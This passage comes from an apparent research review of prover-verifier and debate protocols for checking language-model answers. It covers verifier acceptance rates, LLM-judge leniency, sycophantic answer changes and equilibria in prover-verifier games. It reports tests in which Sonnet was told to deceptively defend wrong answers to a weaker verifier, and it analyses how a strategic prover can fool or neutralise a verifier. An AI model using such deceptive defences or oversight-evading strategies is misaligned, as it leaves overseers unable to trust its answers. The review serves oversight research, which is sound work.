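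The gap for the stronger pair was +49.1 points in mathematics (89 questions) and +17.1 in biology and medicine (147 questions). Counting final answers, Gemini accepted right answers at 2.1 times the rate of wrong ones in mathematics and 1.4 times in biology and medicine. This difference is in the direction expected if errors of reasoning are easier to find, but it could be due to chance. The gap in engineering was −24.3 points (25 questions), which could easily be due to chance too.

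Sedoc and colleagues reported a gap of +4.3 points for a third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 checked by Sonnet 4.6. But Zhang and colleagues say that the records for this pair omit answer changes, so nobody can tell which answers the verifier accepted unchanged. The +4.3 figure probably counts every accepted answer, including revised ones, and isn't comparable with the others.

### Why acceptance might point the wrong way

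Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges Sonnet's answers when it can only partly evaluate them and accepts them when it can't evaluate them at all. The answers it can't evaluate are presumably those to the hardest questions, and therefore the ones most often wrong.

This could produce a negative gap even if Haiku never accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones on the same kind of question. In a hypothetical test, Haiku half understands 200 questions and understands nothing about another 300. Sonnet is right on 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Haiku accepts answers at random within each group, 20% of them in the first and 40% in the second. It therefore accepts 40 answers from the first group and 120 from the second, including 12 right answers from each. Precision is 15%, while 19% of the withheld answers are right.

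These invented numbers are close to the real ones, but that doesn't confirm the explanation. If Haiku accepted whatever it couldn't evaluate, it should have accepted more answers on the harder exam. Instead, it accepted 31% of them unchanged, compared with 51% to 77% in its runs on GPQA Diamond. The hypothesis can hold only in a weaker form, in which Haiku withholds most answers everywhere but fewer of the ones it doesn't understand. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious than the earlier paper and call this account one possible explanation.

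In an independent study, *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, including GPQA Diamond. The verifiers asked no questions and tended to solve the problem themselves, then compare results. The study suggests that they rejected more correct answers on harder problems because their own solutions were more often wrong. In the hard set, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections.

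That would explain why Haiku accepted only a quarter of the right answers on Humanity's Last Exam. It could also explain a negative gap. If Haiku makes the same mistake as Sonnet, it will accept the wrong answer, which matches its own, and reject the right one. Both models come from Anthropic, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that related models find each other's errors convincing.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar inversion on hard reasoning problems, which models solved only 10% to 30% of the time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers a verifier accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The verifiers scored lower, which means they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, as Haiku appeared to do. Better problem-solvers were no better at verifying answers to these problems. On hard mathematics, balanced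 accuracy levelled off at around 65%.

Having Haiku answer the 513 questions on its own several times would test the two explanations and take little compute. If shared mistakes are the cause, the wrong answers Haiku accepted should often match its own. If Haiku accepts answers it can't evaluate, its own answers to those questions should vary more from one sample to the next, as guesses would.

A mandatory challenge is unlikely to help much if the verifier doesn't understand the topic or shares the prover's mistake. Without understanding the topic, the verifier can ask a question but can't judge the reply. If it shares the prover's mistake, it will probably accept the reply.

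### How often model judges accept wrong answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate another model's output as valid or invalid. *Judging the Judges* (2024) described a leniency bias in such models. It assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with some probability, and otherwise marks the answer correct with a second probability. The estimates for GPT-4 were 0.87 and 0.69, which means that it passed about 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69). For Llama 2 70B they were 0.66 and 0.99, so it passed about 34%.

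A more recent test on an open-ended task found much higher rates. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and 14 models then judged it. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

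A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback is only 1.28 times as likely to accept valid feedback as invalid feedback. About 92.5% of the feedback was valid, so this judge's approval would raise the chance that a piece of feedback is valid to just 94%. Its overall accuracy would be about 91%, but only because so little of the feedback was invalid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). It was therefore 1.8 times as likely to accept valid feedback as invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues also tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Valid feedback was thus only 1.4 times as likely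 to pass the veto as invalid feedback, so acceptance by the 14 judges together provided little evidence that feedback was valid.

The verifiers in the dialogues accepted wrong answers much less often. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 5% of wrong final answers on GPQA Diamond, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of wrong first answers on Humanity's Last Exam. Being able to question the prover may have helped, but the models were also newer, the instructions differed and the problems had definite answers. The dialogues also withhold an answer if the prover revises it or the rounds run out, while Jain and colleagues counted an answer as rejected only if the judge's verdict was "invalid".

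Over-acceptance may get worse as provers improve. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it. Even if Qwen2.5-72B had accepted every right solution from Qwen3-32B, its acceptance would have raised the odds that a solution was right by a factor of only 1.2 (1/0.83). For Llama-3.1-8B, the factor could have been as high as 3.1.

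### A warning that needs an answer key

Computing the selection gap requires knowing which answers are right, so users without an answer key cannot tell from a collapsed gap that the verifier is unable to judge the answers. Sedoc and colleagues argued in May 2026 that they could, and that the protocol "knows when it cannot be trusted", but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that the gap cannot be computed without the right answers.

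A user with new questions sees only the verdicts, the revisions and the length of each dialogue. Coverage, the share of answers the verifier accepts, is not a reliable guide to whether those answers are right. Haiku did accept fewer answers on the harder exam. But GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16% of the chemistry answers, and all of those were right, while Gemini accepted 52% of the answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and 41% of those were wrong.

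The user can instead have an expert check a sample. With 100 accepted and 100 withheld answers, the 95% interval for the gap extends at most about 14 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a gap of +42 points, but not to distinguish −7 from zero. For Haiku, even the full set of 513 questions wasn't enough to make that distinction.

Jain and colleagues reuse human labels from a few models to correct judges' ratings of new ones. They use the labels to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid feedback, then adjust the ratings accordingly. With five labelled models, the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback fell to 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that a judge's acceptance rates stay about the same across models. The drop from 68% to 17% in Zhou and colleagues' study shows that this assumption can fail badly, so a user who switches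 to a stronger prover should have an expert check a new sample.

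## How provers respond to challenges: defending wrong answers and giving up right ones

A prover can mislead a verifier by defending a wrong answer so well that the verifier accepts it, or by dropping a right answer only because the verifier questioned it. In tests with Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, deliberate deception rarely worked. Giving up right answers is a bigger problem for some models, and one gave up about half of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?".

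### Deliberately wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend a wrong option each time. In a "naïve" test, Sonnet picked a plausible wrong option and argued for it. In a "strategic" test, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku, the verifier, had its usual instructions and no warning.

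Haiku accepted 12 wrong answers (6.1%) in the naïve test and 18 (9.1%) in the strategic one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). Sonnet never switched to the correct answer in either test.

These rates are not an upper limit on what a deceptive prover could achieve. Soundness has to hold against the best possible strategy, while the tests give average results for two fixed instructions. A more flexible prover could do better, as the p-value of 0.307 shows. The test behind it uses only the questions on which one strategy worked and the other failed, and only one split of those questions gives that value. The naïve defence alone succeeded on 9 questions, the strategic defence alone on 15, and both on 3. A prover that could use whichever defence worked on each question would have fooled Haiku on 27 questions (13.6%).

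The small overlap also suggests that success depended more on the dialogue than on the question. If so, retries would help a deceptive prover a lot. With an independent 9.1% chance on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in six attempts 44% of the time. It could also adapt its arguments to the verifier's objections, and developers could train it to deceive. Sedoc and colleagues assume an honest prover and warn that a strategic one, or two models working together, could defeat their protocol.

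Haiku did worse against honest mistakes, accepting 7 of 47 (14.9%). The difference from the naïve test is borderline (p = 0.06 in Fisher's exact test), and the difference from the strategic test could easily be due to chance. If Haiku really does worse against honest mistakes, the choice of questions may explain it. The honest mistakes were all on questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, while the deceptive tests also included about 150 questions that Sonnet could answer. Haiku probably knows more about those easier questions too. The published totals don't show how many of the accepted deceptions were on the hard questions. If all 18 in the strategic test were, Haiku would have accepted about 38% of the deceptions on those questions.

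A sincere mistake may also be harder to spot, because Haiku may share it. A prover that knows the right answer has to invent a false step, and it may not do this well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for false statements and required each one to stick to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. A model not trained to be truthful might be a more dangerous prover than Sonnet.

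### What consultancy experiments found

A prover that defends an assigned answer is much like the consultant in earlier research on AI oversight. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a weaker judge questions that model before deciding. Julian Michael and co-authors introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate between two models. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

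Michael and co-authors, Khan and co-authors (2024) and Kenton and co-authors (2024) all found that judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the human judges' errors in the 2023 experiment arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage was clearest when the models could read a text that the judge couldn't see. It was smaller in Kenton and co-authors' tests, where judges could often see all the information.

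Two later experiments measured what people believed before and after the discussion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both consultant and debater.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
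| *AI Debate Aids Assessment* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Consultancy didn't make people more accurate in either experiment. In the COVID-19 experiment it also tended to raise their confidence whether or not they were right, which is a bad result for a procedure meant to justify trust.

Carro and colleagues' comparison with debate is hard to interpret because the debate group started from a much lower accuracy. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 80 people for consultancy and 92 for debate. At those sizes, the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy has a 95% interval from about −6 to +24 points. Debate also gave mixed results when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

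None of these comparisons shows whether the judge's questions helped, because debate adds a second model as well as changing the judge's role. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In preliminary runs with one model, they let the judge ask questions between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy, which they say agrees with Khan and co-authors' findings. A small benefit is still possible, but there is no good evidence for one.

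Elasky and colleagues' main experiments are closer to a prover-verifier protocol in that the model defended its own answer to a programming or logic problem, though the judge asked no questions. Letting the model argue for its answer made judges agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. By the odds rule, that makes agreement less informative. For example, if a judge accepts 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3. If a persuasive argument adds 15 points to both rates, the ratio falls to 2.1. A challenge has to make up for this loss before it adds any evidence.

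An independent critic helped with three of the five pairs of models. It cut by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, and judges rejected about as many right answers as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims.

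Haiku's 91–94% rejection rate in the deceptive tests isn't directly comparable with the much weaker human results, because judges in consultancy had to choose between two answers, while Haiku could reject an answer without knowing the right one. Haiku also failed to accept a third of Sonnet's right answers, so part of its success against deception came from being strict with all answers.

### Right answers given up under questioning

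Models often change a right answer when a user disagrees with it or merely asks if they are sure. Researchers usually study this as sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) traces this line of research to the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and co-authors (2023), in which models revised their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and often became less accurate.

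Newer models vary widely in how they respond to challenges. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model had 133 right answers before being asked "Are you sure?" and 67 afterwards, so it gave up at least 66 right answers. Another went from 131 to 132, correcting 10 wrong answers and giving up 9 right ones. Gemini 3 Pro was the most stable. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that DeepSeek kept between 56.6% and 69.1% of its correct answers, depending on how the user questioned them. On clinical questions, most of the ten models in *AusClinBench* (2026) kept a correct answer after a one-line challenge, but that result came from separate scripts and can't be reproduced with the benchmark's own software.

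A challenge can also lead a model to correct a mistake. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how often four small open models corrected wrong answers and gave up right ones when challenged. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and wrote a reply before giving its final answer. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (word fragments), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%. The share of right answers it gave up rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on giving the model enough tokens to work through the question again.

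Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in Sonnet 4.6, the prover in most of the GPQA tests. Six models followed two counters through a series of updates and judged whether one counter ended above a threshold. Huang and Zhang then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback. Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points when the user expressed mild doubt and by 51 points when the user stated the opposite answer with some confidence.

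Sonnet did better because it redid the calculation. Only 15% of its replies showed numerical work without pushback, compared with 70–91% under four of the six kinds of polite pushback. The challenge contained no information about the right answer, so a user might get much of the same benefit by telling Sonnet to show its work before it answers.

Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite answer. The difference was 16.5 points, and Haiku usually switched without redoing the calculation. If Haiku were the prover, its answers might be less reliable after a challenge than before it.

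The wording of a challenge matters too. On moral questions, the models that changed their verdicts most when the user stated an opposing opinion mostly differed from those that changed them most when the user only expressed doubt. A verifier that asks "How does step 3 follow?" may therefore get a different reaction from one that says "I think the answer is B". Neither Lee nor Huang and Zhang tested questions about a specific step, which the verifier asks in Sedoc and colleagues' protocol.

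That protocol also has the prover write out an argument before the first challenge, which may make it less likely to change its answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's earlier answer with a full written calculation, either correct or with one corrupted step. Under one kind of challenge, Sonnet gave up the correct calculation in 6% of replies and corrected the corrupted one in 57%. Under another, the figures were 4% and 38%. When a wrong answer came without a calculation, Sonnet gave it up much more often under the same challenges.

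Reconsidering helps less when a question requires no calculation. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without new information made models give up correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. That study covers short factual answers, and a model that misremembers a fact may be unable to find the mistake by thinking longer. This could explain the conflict with Lee's results, but the two studies also used different models and methods.

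### What revisions do to coverage and precision

Sedoc and colleagues instruct the prover never to contradict its earlier statements, but also to correct any error and change its answer. Their protocol withholds every revised answer, even a correct one.

Giving up right answers lowers coverage. Suppose the prover drops 10% of its remaining right answers each time the verifier asks a question. Even a perfect verifier could then accept at most 90% of the right answers after one question, 81% after two and 59% after five. In practice the loss would probably slow, since the answers that survive the first question are likely to be the ones the prover is surest of. In the completeness bound, dropping a right answer counts as an inadequate reply and lowers *a*.

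Changes to wrong answers also lower coverage, but they raise precision. If the verifier accepted every answer that the prover didn't revise, the odds rule would become

odds for an unrevised answer = odds before × (share of right answers kept / share of wrong answers kept)

A challenge makes unrevised answers more reliable whenever the prover keeps a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. The verifier doesn't need to understand the topic, because the prover does the checking.

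The table applies this rule to Lee's results. The last two columns are calculated from his figures. They give a maximum for the share of answers kept and a minimum for their accuracy, because a model may also swap one wrong answer for another. (ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions.)

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy of all answers | Answers kept (at most) | Accuracy of kept answers (at least) |
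|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | 65.8% → 64.5% | 90% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | 66.0% → 71.7% | 76% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | 70.5% → 74.3% | 78% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | 85.9% → 89.8% | 90% | 92.1% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | 76.6% → 75.4% | 82% | 81.9% |

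In the last row, the challenge slightly lowered OLMo's overall accuracy, but the answers it kept were more accurate than its original answers. Overall accuracy depends on how many right and wrong answers there are to begin with. Lee shows that it rises only if the starting accuracy is below this break-even point:

break-even accuracy = correction rate / (correction rate + rate of giving up right answers)

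For OLMo on this test, the break-even point is 74.2%, just below its starting accuracy of 76.6%. This limit doesn't apply to the accuracy of the kept answers, because they exclude every revised answer.

The figures also support the decision not to trust revised answers. When Qwen3-4B changed its answer on MMLU with the longer limit, the new answer was right at most 62% of the time, compared with at least 74.7% for the answers it kept. At most 47% of OLMo's revised answers on ARC-Challenge were right.

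If a system withholds revised answers, even a change from one wrong answer to another is useful. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Claude corrected only 12–24% of its wrong answers to answerable questions, but it replaced another 20–29% with new wrong ones. The system would withhold both groups.

The dialogues on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam show the net effect of questioning on the prover. Zhang and colleagues give the number of right first answers, and the published accuracy gives the number of right final ones:

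| Prover and verifier | Test | Right first answers | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 190 of 198 | 187 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 153 of 198 | 154 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 151 of 198 | 147 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 215 of 513 | 234 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 96 of 513 | 103 |

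Questioning made little difference to accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where most first answers were right, but raised it on the harder exam, where most were wrong. Lee's break-even rule would predict this pattern, though the changes on GPQA Diamond are small enough to be noise.

On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet must have given up at least 4 of the 50 right first answers that Haiku didn't accept unchanged. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 corrected at least 19 wrong answers, but the protocol withheld all the corrected answers because they were revisions.

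In the appendix runs, Haiku accepted 9 fewer right answers with the mandatory challenge than without it, but it isn't clear how much of this drop comes from revisions. Sonnet may have given up more right answers when Haiku had to question them, or Haiku may have rejected more of Sonnet's defences. The public run records should show which happened. If Sonnet gave up the answers, letting it reason at greater length in its replies might help. If Haiku wrongly rejected the defences, a better verifier would be needed.

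## Rewards, order of moves and equilibria

The dialogues on GPQA Diamond used models that didn't learn from one question to the next. If developers train a prover on the verifier's verdicts, it will learn to send whatever the verifier accepts. Acceptance may then stop being evidence that an answer is right. Whether this happens depends on how each side is rewarded and which side must choose its strategy first.

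### A prover that always argues for "yes"

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for two neural networks. The prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends the verifier one message. The verifier then gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Each side pays a penalty, averaged over all questions:

verifier's penalty = −log₂(probability given to the correct answer)

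prover's penalty = −log₂(probability given to "yes")

A probability of 99% costs 0.01, 50% costs 1, and 1% costs 6.64. The verifier therefore wants to be right, while the prover wants to hear "yes" whatever the truth is. If the correct answer is "yes", they want the same verdict and the prover has a reason to send good evidence. If it is "no", the prover has a reason to deceive. (Later work splits these two roles between a helpful and a sneaky prover.)

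Anil and colleagues want the verifier to end up both complete and sound, without any error.

### How a verifier learns to ignore the prover

A small game, adapted from the paper's appendix, shows what can go wrong. The correct answer is "yes" half the time. The prover can show its evidence, which means sending a proof when the answer is "yes" and admitting that it has none when the answer is "no". It can't fake a proof. Or it can stay vague and send the same empty message every time. The verifier can check, giving "yes" 99% if it sees a proof and 1% otherwise, or it can ignore the message and always say 50%. (The original lets the verifier go to 0% and 100%, which makes some penalties infinite.)

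| | Verifier checks | Verifier ignores the message |
|---|---|---|
| Prover shows its evidence | prover 3.33, verifier 0.01 | prover 1, verifier 1 |
| Prover stays vague | prover 6.64, verifier 3.33 | prover 1, verifier 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can lower its penalty by changing only its own strategy. The top left cell is an equilibrium. If the prover became vague, its penalty would rise from 3.33 to 6.64, and if the verifier stopped checking, its penalty would rise from 0.01 to 1.

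The bottom right cell is also a Nash equilibrium. The verifier gains nothing by checking when the prover sends no evidence, and the prover gains nothing by sending evidence that the verifier ignores. Two networks that learn at the same time can get stuck here, and the verdict then gives no information about whether the claim is true. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem because neither side can escape it alone.

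In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other side will see it and pick its best reply. Suppose the verifier leads. If it commits to checking, the prover's best reply is to show its evidence, and the verifier's loss is 0.01. Its loss would be 1 if it committed to ignoring the message, so it commits to checking.

If the prover moves first, the result is the opposite. If it shows its evidence, the verifier checks, and the prover loses 3.33. If it stays vague, the verifier outputs 50% every time, and the prover loses only 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of putting out so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

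The logarithm makes vagueness the better strategy for the prover. A well-calibrated verifier gives "yes" an average probability of 50% here, whatever the prover sends. Because the logarithm penalizes low probabilities very heavily, the prover does better with a steady 50% than with 99% half the time and 1% the other half.

With a simpler reward, whether the prover benefits from showing its proofs depends on how often its claims are true. Suppose the prover earns a point for each accepted claim, the verifier earns a point for each correct verdict, and the verifier adapts to the prover. If 40% of the claims are true, a verifier that sees no evidence will reject everything, so the prover does better by showing its proofs. If 60% are true, the verifier will accept everything without evidence, so the prover does better by withholding it.

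### Which orders of play work

The prover always speaks before the verifier decides. The order of play is about when each side settles on its strategy, and whether this happens before or after the two sides see the question. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders:

| Order in which things are settled | Is a reliable protocol always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium reliable? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
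| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, then question | Yes | No | Verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Prover stays vague |
| Any of the four orders in which the verifier sees the question first | No | No | Verifier needs no evidence |

The last row covers cases where the verifier picks a strategy for one known question. "Always say yes" is a perfect strategy if the answer to that question is "yes", but it is useless for any other question.

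The good result for a verifier that moves first has a short proof. Anil and colleagues assume that at least one rule available to the verifier is complete and sound without error. If the verifier commits to such a rule, the prover's best reply is to send correct proofs, and the verifier incurs no loss. The verifier would incur a loss under any rule that some prover could fool, or that rejects a true claim whatever the prover sends, so it won't choose one.

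The checker for greatest common divisors in Amit and colleagues' experiment is the simplest case of a verifier that moves first, because its rule was fixed before the prover's training began. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a game in which one model solves the problem and others translate its solution for the verifier. But the judging side shouldn't move first in every game. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover moves first, because a prover that always gives correct answers wins that game against any opponent.

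### Testing a trained verifier against a stronger prover

Computing how a prover would reply to every change in the verifier is hard, so Anil and colleagues trained both networks in alternation, without a leader. They could do this because every equilibrium with a leading verifier is also a Nash equilibrium. But some Nash equilibria are not equilibria with a leading verifier, so they had to test afterwards whether training had found a good equilibrium.

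High accuracy during training doesn't show that the verifier is reliable, because it may have learned to spot a habit that gives away this particular prover's false claims. To test for this, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In a harsher test, they replaced the prover with a direct search for the message that would most convince the verifier.

One task was a larger version of the game above, with 16 possible messages. The verifier accepted all true claims and rejected all false ones in both tests. In the other task, the prover saw a 10-by-10 image containing a red or blue plus sign and always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where. If the plus was blue, the prover learned to send its position. If it was red, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch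 it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim. In the best of four training runs, the frozen verifier rejected all false claims from the retrained prover and 99% of them when the search chose the messages.

For comparison, they trained verifiers with a prover that earned its reward for correct verdicts. These verifiers also accepted every true claim, but they rejected none of the false ones once the prover tried to deceive them. A verifier that has met only helpful provers has no reason to learn to check. (The paper's tables call these figures precision, while the captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity makes sense, because a verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of zero.)

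Both tasks are tiny, and each has a simple way to check a claim. The verifier never asks a question, and Anil and colleagues left games with several rounds for later work.

### Several rounds and the worst case

*Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, extended the game to several rounds of questions and to more than one prover. It also identified a weakness in the earlier theory, which assumes that the verifier makes no errors. Most experts believe that a small chance of error, like the one in the graph test, gives interactive proofs much of their power. If the verifier never accepts a false claim, these proofs work only for problems in the class NP, whose true claims have short written proofs that a fast program can check.

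Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if the highest probability of rejecting a true claim and the highest probability of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. They state that once errors are possible, being a verifier-leading equilibrium of the 2021 game is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

To show that it isn't necessary, they give a valid protocol that always accepts true claims when the prover is honest and accepts false ones at most 5/8 of the time. It isn't an equilibrium, because the prover can raise its chance on one false claim from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending a different message. (Their example for the other half doesn't work as printed. The prover could do better by changing its message on one question, so the strategies given aren't an equilibrium.)

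A hypothetical case shows why an equilibrium might not be valid. Suppose there are common questions and rare ones, and half of each have the answer "yes". The verifier can switch at random between three rules:

- Rule A is right about all common questions and wrong about all rare ones.
- Rule B is wrong only about the common questions whose answer is "no".
- Rule C is wrong only about the common questions whose answer is "yes".

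If the verifier uses its three rules equally often, it is right two-thirds of the time on every question, so the protocol is valid. But the reward is averaged over all questions, so if only 10% of them are rare, the verifier does better by giving up accuracy on those. It minimizes its average penalty by using rule A 80% of the time, which makes it right 90% of the time on common questions but only 20% of the time on rare ones. The protocol is then no longer valid.

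Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use the worst case instead of the average:

verifier's penalty = worst false-rejection rate + worst false-acceptance rate

prover's penalty = worst false-rejection rate − worst false-acceptance rate

"Worst" means the highest rate on any single question. Their main theorem is that, for problems with a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof "if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium" of this game.

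The term "approximate" covers even very weak verifiers. If the best possible verifier has a total error of 0.1, any verifier whose total error is less than 0.9 higher still qualifies. A protocol that accepts true claims 51% of the time and false ones 50% of the time is valid, although acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.02. Repeating the test widens this gap only if the verifier doesn't make the same mistake each time.

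A similar theorem covers two provers that can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during questioning, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. A third theorem shows that an equilibrium of the right kind is a valid zero-knowledge proof, but it doesn't prove the converse.

The paper lists the kinds of problem that each version can handle in theory:

| Version | Provers | Form | Class of problems |
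|---|---|---|---|
| adp (the 2021 game) | 1 | One message, no questions | NP |
| mac | 2, one helpful and one not | One message, no questions | MA (like NP, but the verifier may toss coins) |
| debate | 2, on opposite sides | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2, on the same side | Several rounds | NEXP (includes problems whose proofs can be exponentially long) |

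*Neural Interactive Proofs* states that nip "corresponds to PSPACE" when the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier can be any fast randomized program. These conditions make the claim more limited than "NIP = PSPACE". It follows from the paper's main theorem and the classical result IP = PSPACE. The result doesn't cover neural networks of a given size, and no theorem says that training will find the equilibrium. The paper's conference slides call reaching these equilibria "challenging" and say that training algorithms still need a lot of progress.

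The first difficulty is that the verifier's worst-case error is harder to estimate from training data than its average error. The paper gives conditions under which a low average error is enough, and also suggests adding an opponent that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst. The second difficulty is making the verifier lead. In theory, the prover should learn much faster than the verifier, so that the verifier is trained against the prover's best reply to each rule it tries. In their message game, Anil and colleagues instead updated the verifier five times for each prover update, which helped stop it from ignoring the prover early on. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use their more advanced training methods in their experiments.

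### Questions compared with a single message

In their first experiment, small networks had to judge whether two graphs with 7 to 11 dots were the same apart from the dots' names. The verifier's network was too shallow to decide this reliably by itself. With nip, it learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly, while none of the other versions did better than the verifier working alone.

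Questions matter here because the verifier can pick a dot at random in one graph and ask the prover for the matching dot in the other. The verifier in the 2021 game sends no messages, so it can't use this method. But debate and mnip allow questions and did no better. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the method is harder to learn with two provers. They attribute the other versions' poor results mainly to the choice of task, so the experiment doesn't rank the versions in general.

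In their other experiment, which is closer to everyday use, GPT-4o defended Python programs and the smaller GPT-4o-mini decided whether each program met its specification. The data came from 4,877 programming problems with two solutions each, one of which GPT-4o-mini had given a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day retrained each model on the dialogues in which it had earned a reward. The baseline was a verifier trained without a prover.

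Every version was somewhat more accurate than the baseline. The largest improvements, around 11%, came from nip and mnip, the two versions in which the verifier questioned provers that argued for acceptance. (It is unclear from the text whether this means percentage points.) Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time, as a rough measure of the worst case. By this measure, mnip did best.

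However, the baseline was weaker than it needed to be because it had learned to reject too often. Training kept only the dialogues with a correct verdict, which reinforced an early tendency to reject. In a second training scheme, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones, starting with 80% of the dialogues and decreasing to none. This made the baseline much more accurate but had a small and mixed effect on the versions with provers, so part of the 11% came from the way the baseline was trained.

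The comparison between questions and a single message also doesn't control for the total length of the prover's text. Each message could have at most 150 words, so a prover that answered four questions could write about four times as much as one that sent a single message. The extra text may have helped as much as the questions did.

The instructions for nip make a challenge mandatory by requiring the verifier to ask a series of questions before it accepts or rejects. But the experiment had no version in which the same verifier could choose whether to question the prover, so it doesn't show the effect of the requirement itself. The verifier's questions also mostly asked the prover to explain the code, and there is no known bound on false passes for questions of this kind.

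### A mandatory challenge as a commitment

Neither paper discusses whether a verifier should be free to skip its questions. But a verifier commits to a mandatory challenge before it sees any answer, so the results on the order of play suggest an argument for requiring challenges. A verifier that is free to choose may stop asking once the prover is usually right, and a prover that adapts can exploit this.

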